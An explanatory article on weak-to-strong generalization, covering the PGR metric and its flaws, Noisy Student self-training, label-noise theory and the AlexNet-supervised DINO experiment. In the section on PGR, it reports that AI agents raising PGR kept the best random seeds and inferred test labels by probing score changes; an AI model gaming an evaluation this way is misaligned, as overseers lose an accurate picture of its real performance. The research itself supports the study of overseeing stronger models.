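# Weak-to-strong generalization in vision, speech and multimodal models

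## How a weak-to-strong experiment works and how it is scored

In weak-to-strong generalization, a capable model trained on the flawed labels of a less capable model can become more accurate than the model that produced them. A label is the answer that goes with a training example, such as "cat" for a photograph of a cat. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI named the effect in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They wanted to know what happens when people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Developers train assistants partly on human judgments of which answers are good, which works as long as people can tell. People often can't tell whether a million lines of intricate code are good, so some of their labels will be wrong. Testing this directly would require a superhuman system, so the team used a small model in place of the human and a large model in place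 of the superhuman system.

Most of the work since then has used text. Researchers have also applied the same setup to images and speech, sometimes as a deliberate test and sometimes because flawed labels were cheaper.

### Three models and a divided dataset

The standard experiment needs a task with known correct answers and two models of unequal strength, both pretrained on a large body of general data. The experimenters fine-tune the small model (train it further) on correct labels to make the weak supervisor. They run the supervisor on new examples and keep its predictions, including the wrong ones, as weak labels. Then they fine-tune the large model on the weak labels alone to make the strong student. Finally, they fine-tune a new copy of the pretrained large model on the correct labels for the same examples, and its score is the ceiling. They test all three models on the same set of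 examples, none of which were used in training.

The ceiling represents how well the large model can perform when it is trained on correct labels. The student and the ceiling model share the same architecture, pretraining and training examples, so the gap between their scores measures how much the bad labels reduced the student's performance. Later researchers have mostly kept this design. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), for example, starts from the same three steps.

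The supervisor labels examples it did not train on, because a network fits its training examples much better than new ones and may memorize their answers. Weak labels on its own training data would be close to a copy of the correct labels, and the student would seem to overcome bad supervision that it never received. Burns and colleagues therefore split each language dataset in half, trained the supervisor on one half and had it label the other. They kept related items, such as questions about the same passage, in the same half. The research group EleutherAI, which repeated the experiment on openly available models, used four portions: correct labels for the supervisor, weak labels for the student, more weak labels to decide when to stop training, and correct labels for the final test. Choosing the stopping point with correct labels would use information that a human supervising a superhuman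 system would not have.

Weak labels are often probabilities, such as "70% likely to be a cat". Training the student on these probabilities closely resembles distillation, an older technique in which one network learns to match another's output probabilities. Engineers normally distill a large network into a small one that takes less compute to run, and they want the small network to copy the large one faithfully. In a weak-to-strong experiment, the student is the larger network and is meant to outperform its teacher, so a faithful copy would be a failure.

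### Performance gap recovered

The usual score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the test right, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 70%. The student has gained 10 of the 20 available points, so PGR is 0.5, or 50%. A student that matches its supervisor scores 0, one that reaches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor scores below 0.

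The division makes results comparable across tasks, but it also causes most of the metric's problems, because a small gap between supervisor and ceiling magnifies small differences in accuracy. With the supervisor still at 60% and the ceiling lowered to 62%, a student at 61% again has a PGR of 50%. Its gain is only one extra correct answer in a hundred, which could easily come from random variation between training runs. A student at 58% has a PGR of −100%.

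Some published results are worse. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, Guo and Yang (2024) had one language model supervise another on school mathematics problems. The supervisor scored 11.6%, the student scored 9.2% and the ceiling was 12.6%, for a PGR of −2.43. In another of their pairings, on questions of everyday ethics, the supervisor scored 79.0%, the student scored 60.5% and the ceiling was 86.5%, for a PGR of −2.44. The two PGRs are almost equal, although the student scored 2.4 points below its supervisor in mathematics and 18.5 points below in ethics.

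When the supervisor scores higher than the ceiling, the formula gives worse students higher scores. On a commonsense test in Guo and Yang, the supervisor scored 89.4% and the ceiling was 89.1%. One of their students reached 90.0% and would get a PGR of about −2, while a student that dropped to 86.6% would get about +9. They rightly mark PGR as invalid there. Tasks that are too easy cause a related problem, and EleutherAI set aside four of its 25 datasets because supervisor, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect. A PGR is therefore of little use without the three raw scores.

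"Ceiling" is also slightly misleading, because a student can score above it. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) studies reward models, which predict which of two answers people would prefer, and reports the distance to the ceiling in points. Its best method scored 0.11 points above the ceiling on average when training and test data came from the same source.

PGR also leaves out a practical comparison. The supervisor was trained on correct labels, and the strong model could have been trained on those directly. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) adds a second ratio for this comparison, the error of a strong model trained on the small correctly labeled set divided by the error of the weak-to-strong student. A ratio below 1 means that training directly on the correct labels gives a better model than training on the weak ones. For example, with a supervisor at 60% accuracy and a ceiling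 of 80%, a student at 76% has a PGR of 0.8. If the strong model reaches 78% from the small labeled set alone, the ratio is 22/24, or about 0.92.

The strong model may also be good at the task before any training on it, so the student needs to be compared with the same model before that training. In the chess experiments of Burns and colleagues, some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model with no puzzle training. The comparison is just as necessary for a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and can often name what is in a picture without task-specific training.

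Finally, if people optimize a score hard enough, it stops measuring what it originally measured. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic search for training methods that raised PGR. Two of the researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning earlier methods, and the agents reached 0.97 in five days. Some agents also tried many random seeds and kept the ones that scored best, or worked out test labels by flipping one prediction at a time and checking how the score changed. When the team applied one of the top methods to a production model, performance rose by half a point, which was within the noise.

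### Why a student can beat its labels

Training pushes the student to reproduce the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones, yet the student can end up more accurate than the supervisor. The simplest explanation is that the student learns the majority label. Suppose there are ten kinds of animal and the supervisor is right 60% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other nine classes. Among a hundred similar photographs of cats, about sixty are labeled "cat" and each wrong class appears four or five times. A network that treats these photographs alike gives them all the same answer, and "cat" matches the most labels, so it gets all hundred right. To reproduce the forty or so wrong labels, it would have to memorize them photograph by photograph.

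In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added ten randomly labeled examples for every correctly labeled one in CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Only about 18% of the resulting labels were correct, but a large network still reached 85% accuracy on a correctly labeled test set. On handwritten digits, they also made the errors favor particular wrong classes, and accuracy held up until the most common wrong label was nearly as common as the right one. Noisier labels required larger training sets. In all of these tests, though, the wrong label depended at most on the image's class and never on the particular image.

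A model's mistakes are rarely like that. Suppose the supervisor labels every husky a wolf. Its overall accuracy may still be fairly high, but the student sees no correct husky labels that could outweigh the wrong ones. The error is systematic because it follows a pattern in the input, and the student can learn that pattern as readily as any other.

A supervisor's errors can also fall between random scatter and a perfectly consistent rule. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) describe what determines whether the student copies such errors. They assume that the labels contain no randomness and that the supervisor gets certain inputs wrong. Their condition, called expansion, is roughly that wrongly labeled examples have many correctly labeled neighbors. If the student tends to give neighbors the same answer, copying a mistake on one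 example leads it to get correctly labeled neighbors wrong too, so training favors dropping the mistake. For example, if a supervisor mislabels only huskies in snow, a student that places them near other huskies may be little affected, but a student that groups pictures by background would learn the error.

What counts as a neighbor therefore depends on the student's features, the internal measurements that a network extracts from its input. In vision these often come from self-supervised pretraining, in which a network learns from unlabeled images, for example by producing matching outputs for two crops of one picture. Experimenters can then freeze the network and train only a linear classifier on its features, known as a linear probe. A probe is cheap and has limited room to memorize odd labels, but it may also lower the ceiling: on a set of language tasks, Burns and colleagues got an average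 of 72% from probes trained on correct labels and 82% from full fine-tuning. (They used probes too for a small image experiment, in which the older network AlexNet labels pictures for self-supervised students.)

Lang and colleagues illustrate how much the features matter with a crude rule that labels reviews as positive if they contain "incredible" and negative if they contain "horrible". A classifier that only counts words can learn only those two words, and it reproduces the rule exactly. A linear probe on the features of a pretrained sentence model corrects some of the rule's mistakes and also does reasonably well on reviews that contain neither word.

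For a simple kind of student one can write down exactly what passes from supervisor to student. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, consider squared error and a student that fits a linear model on fixed features. Split the supervisor's error into a part $e_{\parallel}$ that the student's features can express and a part $e_{\perp}$ that they cannot, and let $A$ be the error that the student would have even with correct labels. Then

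$$\text{supervisor's error} = \|e_{\parallel}\|^2 + \|e_{\perp}\|^2, \qquad \text{student's error} = A + \|e_{\parallel}\|^2,$$

and the student's gain is $\|e_{\perp}\|^2 - A$. It inherits in full every mistake it can express, and sheds the rest. Equally accurate supervisors can thus be very unequal teachers. In one two-dimensional example the supervisors' average error is 5 in both of two cases, and the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The algebra does not cover full fine-tuning of a deep network, where the student's features change during training.

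Experiments on language models support the same conclusion. Burns and colleagues built supervisors that used only a subset of the student's own features. The student could imitate these supervisors perfectly, and it hardly improved on them. They then flipped correct labels at random until the error rate matched that of the supervisors. Students trained on those labels were much more accurate than the labels themselves.

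### The 2023 results on text

Burns and colleagues ran their main experiments on models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. On 22 language datasets, naive training (direct training on the weak labels) typically recovered about half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4. In reward modeling, PGR was usually around 10% and almost never above 20%. In chess, students recovered over 40% of the gap in some close pairings and almost nothing from the smallest supervisors. On the language tasks, adding a confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% when the gap between supervisor and student was widest. Students also overfitted to the weak labels. When the gap was wide, accuracy on correct labels often rose at first and then fell before the student had gone through the data once. Stopping at the best moment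 would have added about 15 percentage points of PGR on the language tasks and 5 on reward modeling, but finding that moment requires correct labels, which the method is not supposed to use.

The confidence loss lets the student disagree with its supervisor:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the student's predicted probability for input $x$, $f_w(x)$ is the weak label, and $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1 at a threshold $t$. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty for departing from a target. The weight $\alpha$ starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others, so the student learns from the weak labels first and then relies more on its own predictions. For example, if the weak label is 0.3, the student predicts 0.9, and the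 threshold is below 0.9, the student's prediction rounds to 1. With $\alpha$ at 0.75, the effective target is then 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, which favors 1 fairly strongly even though the weak label favored 0.

The confidence loss adjusts its threshold so that exactly half of each batch counts as a yes. This builds in the known balance between the classes, and Burns and colleagues consider it practical only when there are few classes, which is a problem for image tasks with hundreds. The loss also did slightly worse than naive training for smaller students. With an 8-billion-parameter student, EleutherAI found that it helped on 16 of 21 datasets, too weak a result to rule out chance. When the OpenAI team included the weak label in the question itself, so that the student could easily copy it, average PGR was about 0.05 even with the confidence loss.

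Other methods target the labels instead. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) attributes the overfitting to the quality of both the supervision and the questions, and reports a higher PGR from a two-stage method that addresses both. Guo and Yang asked the supervisor each question several times in varied form and kept the half of the examples with the most consistent answers. This beat naive training in most of their pairings. The filter removes questions that the supervisor answers inconsistently, but it can keep wrong labels when the supervisor makes the same mistake every time, such as calling a husky a wolf.

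## Noisy Student and earlier training on imperfect image labels

Computer vision researchers trained networks on imperfect labels for years before anyone used the term weak-to-strong generalization, mostly to save money, since careful labels are expensive and photographs are nearly free. In *A Brief Introduction to Weakly Supervised Learning*, Zhou describes three kinds of imperfect supervision. Supervision is incomplete when only some of the images have labels, for example when a team downloads a million animal photographs and pays people to label ten thousand. It is inexact when the labels are coarser than the task requires, as when a street photograph is labeled "car" but the network has to learn where the car is. It is inaccurate when some labels are wrong, for example because an annotator mistook a husky for a wolf. Many real datasets have more than one of these faults.

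The weak labels in a weak-to-strong experiment are inaccurate, and the errors come from a model rather than a human annotator. Self-training starts with incomplete labels and fills the gaps with a model's own predictions, which makes the dataset inaccurate too.

### Hashtags and web text

In *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining*, Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues (2018) at Facebook trained networks to predict the hashtags that users had put on up to 3.5 billion public Instagram images. They did little cleaning beyond merging synonyms such as #brownbear and #ursusarctos. Hashtags are imperfect labels because people tag things that aren't visible and leave out things that are. They then trained the networks further on ImageNet, a standard collection of about 1.3 million hand-labeled photographs in 1,000 classes. The largest network, pretrained on 940 million images, classified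 85.4% of ImageNet test images correctly. Networks trained on ImageNet alone stayed just under 80%, however large they were.

Most of this benefit was in the features. With the pretrained network frozen, a linear probe trained on ImageNet's correct labels reached 83.6%. The features were less useful for locating things. Hashtag pretraining scored 65.3% on locating points on the human body, compared with 67.0% for ImageNet pretraining, which is not very surprising since hashtags contain no locations. *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (2022) places hashtags between manual labels and self-supervision in both cost and information, and warns that networks may learn or amplify harmful associations from them.

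Text from the web can also serve as imperfect labels. In *SimVLM*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2021) trained a vision-language model on images paired with alt text, the short descriptions that web pages attach to pictures. The model received an image, sometimes with the first words of its description, and learned to predict the remaining words. After further training on a benchmark of questions about images, the largest version scored 80.0, against 76.6 for the best earlier model in their comparison. The phrase "weak supervision" in the paper's subtitle refers to the noisy web text, and the experiment involves no weaker model.

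### How much random error a classifier tolerates

Mahajan and colleagues had no good way to measure how many of their hashtags were wrong, so they tested the effect of adding more errors. Replacing 10% of the hashtags with random ones lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, and replacing 25% lowered it by about two. These figures come from linear probes trained on correct labels, so they measure only the damage to the features.

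Rolnick and colleagues trained classifiers directly on much noisier labels. Their ImageNet experiment used five randomly labeled images for every correctly labeled one, so about one label in six was right. A fairly small network still had the correct class among its top five guesses for 70% of test images. On handwritten digits, they added a hundred random labels for every correct one, so about 11 labels in 101 were right, compared with about 10 by chance. A convolutional network still reached 91% accuracy, while a single-layer perceptron reached about 40%. Larger networks generally tolerated the noise better.

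Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved where the limit lies when errors fall evenly on all wrong classes. Suppose there are $K$ classes and a label is wrong with probability $p$. The correct class then appears with probability $1-p$ and each wrong class with probability $p/(K-1)$, so the correct one stays the most common as long as

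$$1-p > \frac{p}{K-1}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p < \frac{K-1}{K}.$$

With ten classes, up to 90% of the labels can be wrong, but fewer than half can be wrong with two. The proof assumes that the training set grows without limit and that the network would converge on the right answer given enough data. It does not apply to systematic errors, such as labeling every husky a wolf.

### Noisy Student

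The best-known case of a vision model learning from a smaller one is Noisy Student, a method from Google. In *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019) first trained a teacher on ImageNet's labels. The teacher, an EfficientNet-B7 with 66 million parameters, reached 85.0% accuracy. They then took unlabeled images from JFT, a Google collection of about 300 million photographs whose existing labels they ignored. Many of these photographs show things outside ImageNet's classes, so a small network guessed a class for each one, and the team kept only images whose guess had a confidence above 0.3. They took at most 130,000 images per class and duplicated some in classes that had fewer. The resulting training set had 130 million images, 81 million of them distinct.

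The student was an EfficientNet-L2 with 480 million parameters and random starting weights. It trained on ImageNet images with their correct labels and JFT images with the teacher's probabilities at the same time, and reached 87.6% accuracy. The team then used this student as the teacher of a new L2, which reached 88.1%. A third round, with a larger share of pseudo-labeled images in each batch, reached 88.4%.

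An L2 trained on ImageNet's labels alone scores 85.5%, so the larger network accounts for 0.5 points of the 3.4-point gain over the first teacher, and the method accounts for the other 2.9. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that earlier networks found especially hard, the method raised the same architecture's accuracy from 49.6% to 83.7%, a far larger gain than on the ordinary test.

Noisy Student adds noise to the student's training by distorting its input images, switching off random units in its network (dropout) and skipping random layers (stochastic depth). The teacher labels clean images using its whole network, and the student is trained to give the same labels to distorted images with parts of its network switched off. Without noise of some kind, a student that copied the teacher's probabilities exactly would have nothing left to learn from the unlabeled images.

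Xie and colleagues measured the effect of the noise using a mid-sized network, EfficientNet-B5, as both teacher and student. With 130 million unlabeled images, the teacher scored 84.0% and the student 85.1%. The student's score fell to 84.6% without the image distortions, and to 84.3% with no noise on the unlabeled images. Adding noise to the teacher as well lowered the student's score to 84.4%. In a smaller run with 1.3 million unlabeled images, the student without noise scored 83.2%, below its teacher's 83.3%. So noise accounts for most, though perhaps not all, of the gain when teacher and student are the same size.

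The student's size also has a large effect, but most of a larger student's gain over its teacher is what the larger network would have got from ImageNet's labels alone. An EfficientNet-B0 teacher at 77.3% produced a B0 student at 77.9% and a larger B1 student at 79.5%. A B1 trained only on the labels scores 79.2%, which accounts for 1.9 of the B1 student's 2.2-point gain. Similarly, a B2 teacher at 80.0% produced a B3 student at 82.0%, while a B3 trained only on the labels scores 81.7%. These runs do show that a somewhat weaker teacher does little harm, since a B3 student with a teacher of its own size scored 82.1%, only 0.1 points higher.

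In the ablation most relevant to weak-to-strong generalization, Xie and colleagues trained students on pseudo-labels alone. They were testing whether to mix pseudo-labels with correct labels or use them one after the other. With teacher and student of equal size, the B0 student fell to 72.6%, almost five points below its teacher, and the B3 student to 76.5%, about five points below. Further training on correct labels raised accuracy to 77.5% and 81.7%, and mixing both kinds throughout gave 77.9% and 82.1%. In this experiment, the students beat their teachers only when they also had correct labels. Xie and colleagues attribute the drop from training on pseudo-labels alone to the JFT images, which differ a good deal from ImageNet's.

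### Self-training since 2025

Researchers still use self-training widely, now mostly with pretrained networks. The survey *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (2025) describes many methods in which a model labels a lightly altered image and then trains to give the same answer for a heavily altered copy. This resembles Noisy Student, except that one model is both teacher and student. *Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* (2025) proposes self-training as a simple baseline for large pretrained vision models. The main practical problem it raises is setting the confidence threshold for accepting a pseudo-label. The threshold should keep out wrong labels, but its best value can change from one round to the next.

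Researchers also use pseudo-labels to correct bad labels in datasets. In *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026), a copy of the network, whose weights are a running average of the network's own, predicts new labels for images whose given labels look wrong. For images that belong to none of the classes, the network learns only which classes they don't belong to.

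The usual complaint about self-training is still that the student copies the teacher's errors. *Pseudo-Label Foreground Quality Weighting for Domain-Generalized Fundus Image Segmentation* (2026) builds on Noisy Student for photographs of the eye, and gives poor pseudo-labels less weight to limit this copying. *Decoupled Pipeline with Proposal Reranking and Score Fusion* (2026) leaves self-training out of its final detector for marine animals, for much the same reason. A simple way to get better pseudo-labels is to use a stronger labeler. *Adapt, Label, Distill* (2026) tunes SAM 3, a large pretrained vision model, on the available labels and has it label images for small, fast detectors. This is good engineering, but it is the opposite of weak-to-strong generalization because a stronger model teaches weaker ones.

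### How the two traditions compare

| | Noisy Student | Hashtag pretraining | Weak-to-strong experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Higher accuracy from unlabeled images | Good features without manual labels | A test of supervising a more capable model |
| Correct labels in the student's training | Yes, throughout | Yes, after pretraining | None for the task |
| Student compared with labeler | Larger in the first round, then equal | The labelers are Instagram users | More capable, often by a wide margin |
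| Source of the student's ability | Correct labels, extra images, noise and size | Hashtags, then correct labels | Pretraining before the weak labels |
| Ceiling | Not reported | Not reported | Correct labels on the same examples |

A real ceiling for the student would be the accuracy of the large network trained with correct labels for both the ImageNet and JFT images, which Xie and colleagues do not report. They do report 85.5% for the large network trained on correct labels, but that network saw only ImageNet's 1.3 million images, while the student saw those and 81 million more. Using 85.5% as the ceiling for their first round gives a PGR of (87.6 − 85.0) / (85.5 − 85.0), or 5.2, which would mean that the student recovered the gap five times over. Without a real ceiling, nobody can tell how much the teacher's mistakes lowered the student's accuracy.

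Hashtag pretraining is almost a weak-to-strong experiment in reverse. The network learns features from unreliable labels, then learns to classify from a small number of good ones. In the experiments of Burns and colleagues, the student already has the features and learns the final task from unreliable labels. Label errors matter more in this case because the student is trained to reproduce its supervisor's answers. A network can learn useful features from predicting hashtags even if many are wrong, because the final classifier never has to reproduce them.

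### Is weak-to-strong generalization a new name for an old practice?

There is a good case that weak-to-strong generalization continues earlier work on training with imperfect labels. Burns and colleagues describe weak-to-strong learning as a special type of weakly supervised learning, and they compare their confidence loss to self-training. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) traces the idea back about fifty years, to self-training and to co-training, in which two models with different views of the data label examples for each other. Xie and colleagues wrote in 2019 that they wanted the student to be better than the teacher, and called this "knowledge expansion" to distinguish it from distillation.

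Lang and colleagues' theory treats training on labels from a weaker model and training on labels from crude hand-written rules as the same problem, and one of their theorems generalizes a classic result on co-training. The *Data-Centric Lens* paper finds that success is associated with overlap density, whether the labels come from a weak model or from rules. Overlap density is roughly the share of examples that contain both a pattern the weak labeler can use and one that only the strong student can use.

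Noisy Student differs from the weak-to-strong setting that Burns and colleagues study. They point out that its student has access to correct labels, starts from random weights, and is only moderately more capable than its teacher. Burns and colleagues are interested in much larger gaps in capability, which they liken to a third-grader supervising a twelfth-grader.

Older theory also doesn't explain weak-to-strong generalization well. Some of it assumes that label errors are random, but a model's mistakes are not. Lang and colleagues find that, if a fraction $\alpha$ of the labels is wrong, an earlier error bound for weak supervision guarantees only that the student's error on the labeled examples is at most $4\alpha(1-\alpha)$. With 20% of the labels wrong, the bound allows a student error of 64%, so it can't explain why a student would be more accurate than its labels.

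Most of the older remedies didn't work well in the language experiments of Burns and colleagues, which suggests that weak-to-strong generalization is not simply the old problem of noisy labels. A loss designed for noisy labels did no better than the ordinary one. Averaging the student's weights over training didn't help either, nor did training it to answer rephrased inputs consistently, which is about the closest text equivalent of Noisy Student's distorted images. Keeping only the supervisor's most confident labels helped when the labels were about 60% accurate but stopped helping at around 70 to 80%. These were preliminary trials without much tuning, so each is weak evidence on its own. The confidence loss, which descends from the older work, did help.

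On balance, weak-to-strong work uses an old training recipe in a new experiment. Noisy Student's results dropped by about five points when its students trained only on pseudo-labels, which suggests that removing the correct labels is a substantial change. But those runs aren't conclusive, because the students had no pretraining, were no larger than their teachers, and trained on images from a different source than the test images.

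## AlexNet labels ImageNet for self-supervised students

Burns and colleagues ran one image experiment alongside their work on text. Unlike Noisy Student, the experiment has a real ceiling and a pretrained student that sees no correct labels for the task. The weak supervisor is AlexNet, a 2012 convolutional network that learned ImageNet's 1,000 classes from correctly labeled training photographs. The team used AlexNet to label the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set, which it had not trained on.

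The students are two networks pretrained with DINO, a self-supervised method from *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021) that matches crops of the same photograph. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, and ViT-B/8 is a transformer that cuts the picture into squares of 8 by 8 pixels. Burns and colleagues froze both networks and trained a linear probe on each, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 of the photographs. They trained the ResNet-50 probe for 20 passes over these images and the ViT-B/8 probe for 5. For the ceilings, they trained probes on the correct labels. They tested everything on the remaining 10,000 photographs.

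Forty thousand images make about 40 per class, of which AlexNet labels about 23 correctly. AlexNet scored 56.6% on the test. The ResNet-50 student reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, and the ViT-B/8 student reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%. The PGRs are therefore

$$\text{ResNet-50: } \frac{60.7-56.6}{63.7-56.6} = \frac{4.1}{7.1} \approx 58\%, \qquad \text{ViT-B/8: } \frac{64.2-56.6}{74.9-56.6} = \frac{7.6}{18.3} \approx 42\%.$$

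Burns and colleagues report a single run of each student. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error in accuracy is about half a point, so both students clearly beat AlexNet. The PGRs are less certain, because a half-point change in student accuracy changes PGR by about 7 points for ResNet-50 and about 3 for ViT-B/8.

### Why the better student recovers less of its gap

ViT-B/8 has much better features than ResNet-50 for this task, and its student gained nearly twice as many points over AlexNet. Its PGR is lower because going from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/8 raised the ceiling by 11.2 points but the student's score by only 3.5. The ViT-B/8 student would have needed to score about 67.2% to match the ResNet-50's PGR.

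AlexNet's wrong labels lowered the ResNet-50 student's accuracy by 3.0 points and the ViT-B/8 student's by 10.7. If AlexNet's errors were scattered evenly over the wrong classes, a student with good features and enough images would end up close to its ceiling. The ViT-B/8 student did not, so either 40 images per class are too few to average the errors out, or many of the errors are systematic and the student learned them.

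The image experiment can't distinguish between these two explanations, but Burns and colleagues ran a test on text that shows how a student handles a mixture of errors. They added random errors to the labels of an easily imitated supervisor, which was built from a subset of the student's own features. A student trained on these labels was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the random errors were added. It averaged out the random errors but kept the systematic ones. AlexNet's labels probably contain both kinds of error.

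Better features may even make systematic errors easier to copy. A network that can tell similar dogs apart may also be able to distinguish the huskies that AlexNet mislabels as wolves from those it labels correctly. In Li and Cai's formula, better features lower the error that the student would have with correct labels, but they can raise the part of the supervisor's error that the student can reproduce. Nobody has measured how much of the 10.7 points comes from this.

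### What DINO had already seen

The experiment removes what Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage, a flaw in the text experiments. Language models learn from human-written text, which contains many examples of people doing the tested tasks well, so a few weak labels may be enough to bring out a skill the model has already seen demonstrated. A superhuman model would have no examples of superhuman performance to learn from, so its knowledge might be harder to bring out.

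DINO is trained without labels or text, so before the probe is trained it can't name a single class, and every link between its features and the 1,000 class names comes from AlexNet. The student's accuracy before any weak labels is therefore no better than chance, or 0.1%, whereas this baseline is hard to determine for language models. A vision-language model such as CLIP, which learned from 400 million images paired with text, would bring the leakage back, since web text often names what is in the picture.

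DINO still had some human help, though. *DINOv2* (2023), which presents a successor to DINO, lists ImageNet's training photographs as DINO's pretraining data. People had picked those photographs to show one of the 1,000 classes, so DINO learned its features from images already selected for this task, even though it never saw the labels. A student pretrained on random photographs from the web would be a stricter test.

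Burns and colleagues name a second flaw, which the image experiment does not fix. Future models will probably have learned a great deal about how people judge things, which would make it easy for them to imitate human mistakes. DINO has learned nothing about how AlexNet classifies photographs, so imitation may be less of a danger here than with human supervisors.

### The 2025 rerun

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) repeated both pairings as a baseline for its work on unfamiliar data. The ViT-B/8 result is an average over ten runs, and the ResNet-50 result is an average over five random splits of the validation set. The figures below are percentages, except the gain, which is in percentage points. The ResNet-50 student's score in the rerun is calculated from its PGR.

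| Student | Run | AlexNet | Student score | Ceiling | Gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2023 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 4.1 | 57.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 2025 | 56.3 | about 62.0 | 64.0 | about 5.7 | 74.0 |
| ViT-B/8 | 2023 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 7.6 | 41.5 |
| ViT-B/8 | 2025 | 54.9 | 66.8 | 74.5 | 11.9 | 61.0 |

The effect held up and was larger. The ViT-B/8 student scored 2.6 points higher than in 2023, even though its supervisor scored 1.7 points lower. As before, ViT-B/8 gained about twice as many points as ResNet-50 but recovered a smaller share of its gap.

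Jeon and colleagues changed two things that could explain the higher scores. To get several different supervisors for the ViT-B/8 runs, they gave AlexNet a new final layer and retrained it from different random seeds. They also tuned the probes' training by searching over learning rates and 30 to 100 passes through the data, whereas Burns and colleagues had used 5 passes for ViT-B/8. The ResNet-50 rerun used the standard AlexNet and still improved, so the tuning is the more likely cause, at least for that pair. If so, the 2023 figures are lower than naive training can achieve with these models.

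The ResNet-50 rows also show that PGR is unstable when the gap is small. The student improved by just over a point, but its PGR rose by 16 points. The PGR had a standard deviation of 5.7 points across the five splits alone.

Jeon and colleagues also tried some of the methods from the text experiments on the ViT-B/8 pair. The confidence loss raised the student's score from 66.8% to 68.3%. This is a little surprising, because Burns and colleagues thought the method practical only for tasks with few classes. Bootstrapping, in which AlexNet trains the ResNet-50 student and that student then labels the images for ViT-B/8, lowered the score to 65.7%. The best method in the comparison used seven supervisors and reached 68.6%, about six points below the ceiling. These figures are all for ordinary photographs. On corrupted ones, the ResNet-50 student often did worse than AlexNet.

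The procedure makes little sense as a way of building a classifier, because AlexNet learned from about 1.3 million correct labels and one could train the probe on those directly. *DINOv2* reports 79.2% for such a probe on ViT-S/8, a smaller DINO network. In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, a classifier on the frozen features of another small DINO network reached 64.5% with only 1% of ImageNet's labels, or about 13 per class. That is slightly better than the much larger ViT-B/8 did in 2023 with 40 of AlexNet's labels per class. The 79.2% also suggests that the ceiling of 74.9% greatly understates how much information ViT-B/8's features contain about these classes. The ceiling is the right reference for measuring how much accuracy is lost to wrong labels on 40,000 images, but it would be higher with more images.

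### How much of the gain comes from the features

A linear probe on a frozen network learns only how to weight existing features, so any information the students have about photographs beyond AlexNet's labels must come from pretraining. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a related result for small networks whose features do change during training. In their model, training on weak labels selects the pretrained features that matter for the supervisor's task and preserves the student's other abilities. They tested this only on synthetic data.

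This gain may not come from better features, because a student can also beat its labels by averaging out their errors. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, separate the two causes for linear regression, which is close to what a probe does. Their teacher is a linear model trained on noisy examples, with a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting. It then labels new examples for a linear student. When both have the same features, the student can beat the teacher only if the teacher's penalty is smaller than the best value. In that case the teacher has overfitted to noise, and a student with a suitable penalty of its own can do better by removing some of that noise.

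Now give the student features that emphasize one direction in the data, as pretraining might, and let $\zeta$ be the correlation between that direction and the true rule, from 0 to 1. For large problems, the difference between the student's test error $\mathcal{L}_s$ and the teacher's $\mathcal{L}_t$ approaches

$$\mathcal{L}_s - \mathcal{L}_t = \Delta - \zeta^2 \Delta_\Gamma .$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference without the special features, and $\Delta_\Gamma$ is never negative. With a well-tuned teacher, $\Delta$ is never negative either, so the student can outperform the teacher only through $\Delta_\Gamma$, and for that it needs features that suit the task better than the teacher's. In simulations with such a teacher, students never outperformed it when their special direction was unrelated to the rule, but did at some penalty strengths when the direction was closely aligned with the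 rule.

Both causes could contribute to the gains with AlexNet's labels. The DINO student with better features gained about twice as much as the other, in both the original and the rerun. This suggests that features account for a good part of the gain, since the two students would probably have gained about the same amount if AlexNet's labels mainly suffered from overfitting that any student could average out. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of features, because the two networks also differ in architecture and, in the original, in how long their probes trained. Neither team reports a better control, which would be to train a new probe on AlexNet's own frozen features with AlexNet's labels. Any gain for that probe would have to come from averaging out errors, and any further gain for DINO would come from its features.

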